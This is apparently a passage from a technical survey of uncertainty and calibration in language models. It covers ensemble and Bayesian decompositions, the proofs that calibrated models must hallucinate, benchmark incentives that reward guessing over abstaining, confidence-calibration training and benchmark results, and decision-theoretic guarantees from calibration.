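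An ensemble of separately trained models is the obvious remedy, but *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that mutual information has no tractable estimator for models of this size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) points out that ensembles also miss any error that all their members share. If two models both assign an answer 50% probability because neither has learned whether it is correct, their uncertainty comes from ignorance, but the decomposition counts it as aleatoric.

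Ensembles that take less compute to train reveal less of a model's ignorance. Models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than independently trained ones, according to a trend that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to small character-level models. Training only small add-on modules (LoRA) after the split cut disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Disagreement also shrinks as models grow, by roughly 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in size. The errors that ensembles miss appear to shrink faster, so ensembles may reveal a growing share of a model's ignorance. The size of that share depends on how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows exactly. All these results concern the next token rather than the truth of an answer.

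Comparing existing models requires no extra training. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), models disagreed more on wrong answers than on correct ones, even among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores. Comparing models can therefore catch some errors that a single model makes consistently.

### Do language models update as a Bayesian would?

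Another approach identifies ignorance from how one model's predictions change as it gets more data. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about missing data, without referring to model weights. For example, a teacher who had seen a student's answers to very many questions could predict the student's next answers, apart from random slips. A language model can generate the missing data itself, but this requires its predictions to be consistent with one another.

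Suppose a coin lands heads once. A Bayesian who began by treating every bias as equally likely now gives heads a probability of 2/3. If they imagine the next toss, heads would raise this to 3/4 and tails would lower it to 1/2, for an average of

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Imagined tosses contain no new information, so on average they must leave the prediction unchanged. This is the martingale property. If $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ are the observed results, then for every $k$

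$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n+k-1}) \mid Z_{1:n}\right] = p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

When the property holds, the predictions along each long imagined run settle on a final bias. The spread of these biases across many runs measures epistemic uncertainty, and the randomness of a toss with a known bias is aleatoric. In principle, this separates the two kinds of uncertainty using a single set of weights.

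Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models 50 simulated coin tosses and had them generate more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 tosses, models left that range more often. The spread for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank too slowly as they saw more tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short runs.

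*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts this result but disputes its practical importance. It measures how much worse a model predicts the next item than an ideal Bayesian does. After 256 examples with two or four possible symbols, two Qwen2.5 models were worse by only 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction, once a 1% share of uniform guessing had been mixed in. This supports using the models to predict the next item, but gives less support for using them to split uncertainty, which needs long imagined runs. Falck and colleagues note that small failures accumulate, so a 1% chance of going wrong at each step becomes a 63% chance of going wrong at least once over 100 steps.

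Results are better on ordinary questions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers kept in context. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt reduced the drift but did not reliably improve calibration. On one set of commonsense questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.13 to 0.20, even though accuracy rose from 50% to 78%. Adding training against drift lowered the ECE to 0.07.

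Written reasoning offers another test. A Bayesian's starting belief should not predict the direction in which reasoning will move it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fitted a line to the change in belief:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ should be zero, but it was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. Beliefs that started higher therefore tended to rise more, or fall less, than those that started lower. On forecasting questions, larger slopes went with worse Brier scores. He and colleagues used another model to infer each belief from the text, which is imprecise. But random errors in the starting belief would push the slope below zero, so they cannot explain the positive slopes.

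Most of the models in these tests are now old, and the tests do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave. Even so, the results show that Bayesian behaviour needs checking before anyone relies on it. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) assumes Bayesian behaviour but filters out generated data that violates the assumption.

### Are two numbers enough?

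Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that one number for each kind of uncertainty is not enough for a system that converses with people. They begin with conflicting definitions. If only two plausible candidates remain and they flatly disagree, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when measured by disagreement, but almost zero when measured by how many candidates remain. Aleatoric uncertainty, the irreducible kind, also depends on the definition. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, the remaining error is irreducible as long as only straight lines are allowed, but a curve would remove it.

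Estimates of ignorance and ambiguity can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so they put the cases in much the same order. One of these experiments used an ensemble of image classifiers, and the result may not carry over to language models.

Their argument about chatbots is more fundamental. The answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. Given only those words, the uncertainty is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic, so the label depends on whether the chatbot is going to ask.

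This problem affects methods for language models. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarified versions of a question and compares the answers. It classes the uncertainty about "What is the lowest # on the FM dial" as mainly aleatoric, because the question does not specify a country. The calculation has the same form as the Bayesian split, but it varies the question instead of the model, and disagreement between the answers counts as aleatoric instead of epistemic. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object that uncertainty cannot be irreducible if asking the user reduces it.

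Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keep the distinction but define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available actions can reduce. If an action will supply some information $C$, such as a user's reply or a search result, its expected benefit is

$$I(Y; C \mid x) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[H(Y \mid x, C)\right]$$

Suppose a model has learned who voiced the snake in each of the two films. Its entropy falls from 0.69 nats to zero once the user says which film they mean, so asking them is worth 0.69 nats. If the model is instead guessing between the two names, its entropy is still 0.69 nats after the user replies. Asking is then worth nothing, but a search that finds the cast list is worth 0.69 nats.

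This is a good answer to the charge that the distinction is arbitrary, but it gives every possible action its own number, which partly supports the objection that two numbers are too few. Kirchhof and colleagues do accept that the two terms remain useful in training, especially for choosing which data to collect. Ou and colleagues instead divide uncertainty by source, into input, parameters, token probabilities and decoding. Their scheme helps a developer find where variation enters, but the benefit of each action is a more direct guide to what a chatbot should do next. However, the benefit measures only a fall in entropy, so a clarification that leads a model to give the same wrong name every time would also score 0.69.

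Tang and colleagues separate world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a model can produce. Their method, CircleClar, asks a model for all plausible answers and has it write a clarified question for each one. It then asks the model each clarified question several times and keeps the original answer if the model repeats it often enough. If several answers remain, this suggests that the model should ask the user; if one remains, that it should answer; and if none remains, that it should abstain. CircleClar recovered the set of available answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Like the sampling methods, though, it can miss an error that a model makes consistently.

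### Keeping ignorance out of the probability

A probability of 50% can describe a fair coin or a claim about which nobody has any evidence. We can record the difference by keeping every probability that the evidence allows and reporting the lower and upper bounds. If all sources agree on 50%, both bounds are 50%, but if some sources say 0% and others say 100%, the bounds are 0% and 100%.

The bounds can also show when a decision is unsettled. In the +1/−9/0 case, answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being correct is above 90%. Bounds of 92% and 97% therefore favour answering, and bounds of 60% and 85% favour abstaining. With bounds of 85% and 95%, the expected score for answering could be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5. Someone could then check the answer, or choose by the worst case and abstain.

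Deciding what belongs in the set is the hard part. The range of an ensemble's predictions leaves out any error that its members share. If the set starts with every possible prior belief, its bounds stay at 0 and 100% however much data arrives. A common remedy is to give each prior the weight of two observations. If a model was right on 7 of 10 similar questions, the bounds are then 7/12 and 9/12, or 58% and 75%. If it was right on 700 of 1,000, they are 69.9% and 70.1%.

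Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, expresses the same idea as an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. A base rate $a$ gives the probability to assume without evidence. The opinion projects to a single probability:

$$P = b + a\,u$$

With a base rate of 0.5, the opinions (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.55, 0.45, 0) both project to 55%:

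$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.55, \qquad 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.55$$

Their bounds, $b$ and $b+u$, are very different: 20% to 90% for the uncertain opinion and exactly 55% for the firm one. With $r$ observations in favour and $s$ against, and the usual prior weight of two,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The uncertain opinion is based on less than one observation's worth of evidence, so one supporting observation would raise its projected probability from 55% to 67%. The firm opinion corresponds to unlimited evidence, so the same observation would not change it. Both opinions support the same bet now, but only the uncertain one gives a reason to look for more evidence before betting.

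Subjective logic can also include trust in a source. Suppose a model's opinion is (0.9, 0.1, 0) and a user's trust in the model projects to 80%. Multiplying belief and disbelief by 0.8 gives (0.72, 0.08, 0.2), which projects to 82%. The user's doubt about the model becomes uncertainty instead of evidence that the answer is wrong.

Applying this to a language model requires a source of evidence. The model's own samples are a poor choice because counting 100 repetitions of the same wrong answer as observations would give that answer a belief of 98%. Graded answers to similar questions are a better source, provided the new question really is similar. Evidential deep learning instead trains a network to produce the evidence counts, but Kirchhof and colleagues list it among the methods whose epistemic and aleatoric estimates were almost perfectly correlated.

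## Why models are overconfident and what training changes

A model's confidence depends heavily on how its developers trained it. In pretraining, they produce a base model by training it to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and answer questions, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Base models tend to be well calibrated, but post-training can undo this. In OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the model's probabilities for multiple-choice options matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning.

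### Why base models invent facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a well-calibrated base model must sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

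Suppose there are a million training documents with one fact each, and 200,000 of these facts appear exactly once. We can estimate the chance that a new document contains a fact missing from the training data as the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, here 20%. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, makes sense because if many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. A model that matches the frequencies of real text must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

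Let $m$ be the share of facts that appear once, $n$ the number of documents, and $r$ an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the model's statements that are hallucinations satisfies

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3r}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Take $m = 0.20$, a million documents, a million false statements for every true one, and miscalibration of 0.01. For 99% certainty ($\delta = 0.01$), the bound is

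$$0.20 - 0.01 - 0.0003 - 0.0062 \approx 0.18$$

so at least 18% of the model's statements of this type are false.

Calibration here means that, among the statements a model generates with a given probability, the average frequency in real text equals that probability. This differs from the calibration of confidence, which concerns how often answers are correct. Pretraining pushes a model towards the first kind of calibration. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements it favours, scaling that probability down would reduce its training error, and a flexible enough model should learn to do so.

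The theorem also assumes that:

- the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change;
- each document contains at most one fact, and all of these facts are true;
- the model writes without a prompt;
- false statements greatly outnumber true ones;
- after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

Kalai and Vempala call the last assumption the most important. A person's habit of eating the same lunch every day violates it, because a model can learn the habit and guess the next lunch correctly. A relaxed version of the theorem allows some statements to be more likely than others, but gives a weaker bound. Real text also violates several of the other assumptions. Kalai and Vempala chose ideal conditions to show that hallucination doesn't depend on bad data, but they concede that some features of real text, such as documents that contain several facts,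 might lower the minimum hallucination rate.

The bound cannot be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that repeats a fact from its training data 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. In the example above, this program would be useless, but it would be almost perfectly calibrated and would hallucinate no more than 20% of the time.

The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. It also does little to explain why models invent references, a notorious type of hallucination. Most real articles appear in several indexes, web pages and CVs, so few references should occur only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that one cause may be the number of facts a model has to store.

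### From lunches to birthdays

Birthdays are a common example of an arbitrary fact, but the bound above fails for them. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so with $\delta = 0.01$ the third term is $3/(0.01 \times 364)$, or 0.82, and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues' later theorem fixes this by treating each birthday as a question with one right answer. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data, and $E$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 99% probability,

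$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \text{miscalibration}$$

If $s$ is 20% and there are 100 million examples, the bound is $0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015$, or 18%, less any miscalibration. With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the bound falls to 8%. The popular claim that a base model gets at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear once is therefore an approximation for large datasets.

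Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general comparison between writing and judging. In the judging task, half the statements are true and half are random false ones, and the model counts as judging a statement true if it gives it a probability above a threshold. If there are many possible false statements and miscalibration is small, the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging. For example, if 10% of the judgements are wrong, at least about 20% of what the model writes is wrong.

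Missing data is only one reason for poor judgements. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spells the word out and correctly counts one. The two models probably had similar training data, so Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to the model itself. Other causes include problems that no computer can solve quickly, questions unlike those in training, and false statements in the training text.

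### Escaping the bound by abstaining

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that can answer "I don't know" escapes the lower bound. They imagine a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, which is compatible with the theorem because the program is miscalibrated in the special sense. If the text answers 20% of questions with facts the program doesn't have, and the program abstains on all of them, its miscalibration is about 0.20, which is enough to remove the bound.

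This miscalibration need not be harmful. It means only that the program abstains more often than the people who wrote the text, and its confidence in every answer could still be perfectly calibrated. Readers can easily take the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to mean that hallucination is inevitable, but Kalai and Vempala warn that it is not.

The theorem also does not show that base models are overconfident. A base model with no information about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365, which accurately represents its uncertainty. A chatbot is overconfident when it states one of those dates as fact.

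### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Suppose two models, Cautious and Bold, can correctly answer the same 70 questions on a 100-question test. Cautious abstains on the other 30 and scores 70, while Bold guesses, gets 3 more right and scores 73.

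| Error penalty | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 73 |
| 1 | 70 | 46 |
| 9 | 70 | −170 |

With no penalty, Bold wins, so a developer who wants to lead the rankings has a reason to prefer it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way and give no credit for abstaining. In the exception, WildBench, another model grades answers from 1 to 10 and may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Giving the model a search engine does not change the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails.

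As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target and a matching penalty for errors. If the penalty is hidden, models that abstain often rank higher when it is harsh and lower when it is mild, so the ranking depends on information the models were not given. If the test states the target, one model can be best at every target by adjusting when it abstains, which they call behavioural calibration. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions with different targets and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

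They also want established benchmarks to adopt such targets, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if the main rankings still rewarded guessing. The proposal relies on models following the instruction, and whether they do is a separate empirical question.

The incentive is mathematically certain, but its role in real training is less so. The survey of benchmarks shows what developers have reason to optimise, but does not measure how much overconfidence this causes. Human preferences may also contribute. If raters prefer an assured tone, training on their ratings will reward it even when the model is unsure. Experiments that change the reward provide more direct evidence.

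### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers often uses the same scoring as the tests, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $c$ along with its answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

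$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model earns the highest average reward, $p^2$, by reporting $c = p$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

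The reward needs the separate point for correctness because, with a proper scoring rule alone, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The penalty must also not outweigh that point. If the Brier term counted double, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn $0.40 - 2 \times 0.24 = -0.08$, and the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and earn zero. The logarithmic score causes the same problem, since an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. Damani and colleagues' proof therefore requires a scoring rule with a limited range.

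They tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. A model with this accuracy would get the same ECE by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE was 0.03. On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

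This is good evidence that the reward matters, since the two versions began as the same model. The improvement was less complete on question sets outside the training data, where the ECE was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. An error of 21 points is still large for anyone who wants to act on the model's confidence, and it is unclear what the model has learned about itself.

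### What a model learns about its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten small open models to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the training and test questions came from different topics. They trained a small classifier to make the prediction from the model's hidden states, together with add-on modules inside the model.

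They compared each prediction with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ the number of options. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 88%.

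Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation rose to 0.73, and it improved for every model and dataset. Part of the improvement may come from the change of format, because the models stated their confidence in text before training and a classifier produced it afterwards.

The results differed widely between subjects, which the average does not show. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predictions on arithmetic correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, while those on medical questions correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model gave high confidence to many medical questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing.

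Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test problems fell between easier and harder training problems in difficulty, whereas medical test topics such as ophthalmology were new. When models trained on arithmetic moved to science or medicine, their predictions also followed consistency. Individual questions less similar to the training data tended to get predictions closer to consistency than to accuracy.

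Models also learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later. When the researchers moved the classifier to the middle of the network, predictions still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy.

If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, its answers are consistent, so training of this kind would probably leave its confidence high unless the training data included similar questions that the model got wrong. A classifier on hidden states can in principle catch repeated errors that sampling misses, but in these experiments that ability did not carry over well to new subjects. Yax and colleagues suggest that a false belief and a true one may look the same from inside the model. Their models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger models that can check an answer step by step might do better.

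### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, but generally underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

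The overall gap therefore depends on which questions a test includes. Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. A model receives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and gives a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the true probability for each guess.

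| Margin | Stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Psychologists have long known this hard-easy effect in people. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. It also makes overconfidence hard to correct. Subtracting the overall excess of 9 points from every number would lower the one-year figure to 25%, still far too high, and the 20-year figure to about 72%, even further below the truth.

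On LifeEval, the five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models were better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE, at 0.025, while Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 79.8% when the true probability averaged 53.0%. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Stated confidence was a multiple of 5% in 91% of the chat models' responses and 61% of the reasoning models' responses.

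Reasoning may explain this advantage, but the reasoning models were also newer or larger than several of the chat models. The study left out 54 hedged answers such as "maybe" and kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the law school set from 230 questions to 86. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 9-point gap does not measure the best models of late 2026.

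### How often current models abstain

More recent figures on abstention come from a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. Its publisher, the testing company Artificial Analysis, now uses a harder version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 open-ended questions, and each model gets every question once, without tools.

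The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with an error penalty of 1. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its responses must be wrong. The remaining 9% are abstentions or partial answers.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer correctly. For Fable this is about 12/21, or 57%. The lowest rate, 4%, belongs to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting. Carbon is not among the three most accurate models in the published summary, so comparing it with Fable requires an assumption about its accuracy. If $a$ is that accuracy, the share of wrong answers is $0.04(1-a)$, and an error penalty of $L$ gives a score of

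$$100 \times \left[a - 0.04L(1-a)\right]$$

The table uses three possible values of $a$.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if $a$ = 20% | 20% | 3.2% | 17 | −9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if $a$ = 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 38 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if $a$ = 60% | 60% | 1.6% | 58 | 46 |

Fable has the highest net score of any model when the penalty is 1. When the penalty is 9, Carbon ranks above Fable if Carbon's accuracy is above about 5%, or about 15% after allowing for rounding in the published figures. At that penalty, Fable would score below zero, which is worse than a model that never answered. If Carbon's accuracy is 40%, it overtakes Fable at a penalty of about 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. Someone who can easily check answers might therefore prefer Fable,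 while someone for whom errors do serious harm might prefer Carbon.

This calculation keeps each model's answers fixed. A model told about the harsher penalty might abstain more often, so Fable might be able to score above −29.

AA-Omniscience records whether a model abstains but collects no probabilities, so it can't show whether the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a model answers 30 questions, each with a well-founded confidence of 60%, and gets 18 right and 12 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model gains 6 points, so answering was the right choice. Yet its hallucination rate on those questions is 100%, because it never abstained. A high hallucination rate can therefore come from overconfidence or from a reasonable willingness to guess. A low rate doesn't prove wide knowledge, since the third-lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small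 model.

Unlike the net score, the company's overall Intelligence Index can fall when a model turns abstentions into correct answers, because it gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If Fable turned 30 of its 270 or so abstentions and partial answers into correct answers, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 60%, because the same 360 wrong answers would be a larger share of the responses that were not correct. The index would fall by about 0.04 points, even though the model answered more questions correctly and made no extra mistakes.

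Net scores have risen quickly. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 40 on the older questions, 7 points above the previous leader, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this lead mainly to higher accuracy. Higher accuracy can raise the net score even if a model gets no better at judging when to abstain, and that judgement does not always improve from one version to the next. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

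### Repeated success on easy tasks

Factual tests concentrate on hard questions, but models also fail at tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks come in families of four similar prompts. The test measures how often a model succeeds on a single attempt and whether it succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and across the prompts in a family.

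The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They could solve every problem family at least some of the time, but their rate of consistent success averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text tasks.

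These rates do not apply to easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also favoured failures that would look absurd to a person. The results do show that a task's apparent simplicity does not reliably predict whether a model will get it right.

Even when high confidence in each attempt is accurate, it can mislead someone who needs every attempt in a series to succeed. If a model has a 97% chance of success each time and its failures are independent, the chance of four successes in a row is $0.97^4$, or 89%. The chance of twenty in a row is 54%.

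## What calibrated probabilities do and do not guarantee to a decision-maker

Training can bring a model's confidence close to its accuracy, and developers can use records of past results to correct much of the remaining gap. Calibrated confidence gives users an exact guarantee that holds whatever their stakes. However, a model can satisfy this guarantee and still not help users choose which answers to act on.

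### The swap-regret theorem

Suppose a user can act on an answer, check it or ignore it. Let $U(a, y)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when the answer is correct ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$). A user who takes a confidence $c$ at face value chooses the action with the highest expected payoff:

$$a^*(c) = \arg\max_a \left[c\,U(a,1) + (1-c)\,U(a,0)\right]$$

Swap regret is what this user could have gained by consistently replacing one chosen action with another. If $a_t$ is the action taken on answer $t$ and $\sigma$ is a rule that gives each action a replacement, the swap regret over $T$ answers is

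$$\max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U(\sigma(a_t), y_t) - U(a_t, y_t)\right]$$

Swap regret is never negative, because $\sigma$ can leave every action unchanged. Inflated is an invented model that assigns 100% or 92% to every answer. In the +1/−9/0 case, someone who trusts it acts on all 100 answers and scores −300. Abstaining each time would have scored 0, so the swap regret is 3 points per answer.

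A model's confidence is calibrated if and only if no user who treats it as the true probability has swap regret, whatever actions and payoffs the user faces. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) credits this theorem to the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra.

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, so the average payoff of each action on these answers is what the user calculated in advance. The user chose the action with the highest expected payoff, so no other action would have done better on average. The same is true at every other confidence level, so no other rule for choosing actions based on confidence alone can raise the total payoff.

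For the converse, suppose that answers with confidence $p$ are correct with a different frequency $q$. It is enough to find one user who would lose from this. Consider a user who announces a probability and whose payoff is 1 minus the squared error. This user announces $p$, but would have gained $(p-q)^2$ per answer by announcing $q$ instead. The user's total swap regret is the calibration-error term of the Brier score, which is 0.232 for Inflated.

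*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) pairs this "no regrets" guarantee with a "no surprises" guarantee that users get the average payoff they expected. In the +1/−9/0 case, a user of the calibrated model Sharp expects 30 points and gets 30, while a user of Inflated expects 60 and gets −300.

Calibration is practical because a developer can calibrate a model's confidence without knowing what anyone will use it for. But the theorem covers only users who rely on that confidence alone, not those who also have information of their own. It also describes only the recorded cases, and new cases may differ from them.

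### Why ECE is a poor guide to harm

The theorem concerns perfect calibration, which real models never reach. The expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of how far they fall short, does not reflect which decisions an error would change.

Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 50 answers, but only 80% are correct. A user in the +1/−9/0 case acts on them all, expecting to gain 25 points, and instead scores 40 − 90 = −50. Now suppose the model assigns 45% confidence to each of 50 answers, and 60% are correct. The user abstains, and would also have abstained if they had known the true figure, so the error doesn't affect their score. The ECE is 0.15 for both sets of answers.

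Hu and Wu give a similar example about rain. A forecaster says 40% on days when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% on days when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% makes the same choice every day as they would with perfect forecasts.

They therefore propose measuring miscalibration by its cost. For a given user, the cost is the payoff gained by replacing each confidence $c_t$ with $\hat{c}_t$, the observed share of correct answers among those with the same confidence. Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such cost among all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1:

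$$\text{CDL} = \max_{U}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U(a^*(\hat{c}_t), y_t) - U(a^*(c_t), y_t)\right]$$

For one user, the loss from miscalibration can exceed swap regret. A user of Inflated who learned the true frequencies would act on the easy answers, abstain on the hard ones and score 30, so the loss is 3.3 points per answer. Swap regret is only 3 because it requires the same replacement for every answer the user acted on. The difference disappears when we take the maximum over all decisions, since some decisions have a separate action for every confidence level.

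CDL and ECE constrain each other:

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

A very low ECE therefore limits every user's loss from miscalibration to a small fraction of their stakes. A high ECE is much less informative, because with an ECE of 0.15, CDL can be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.30.

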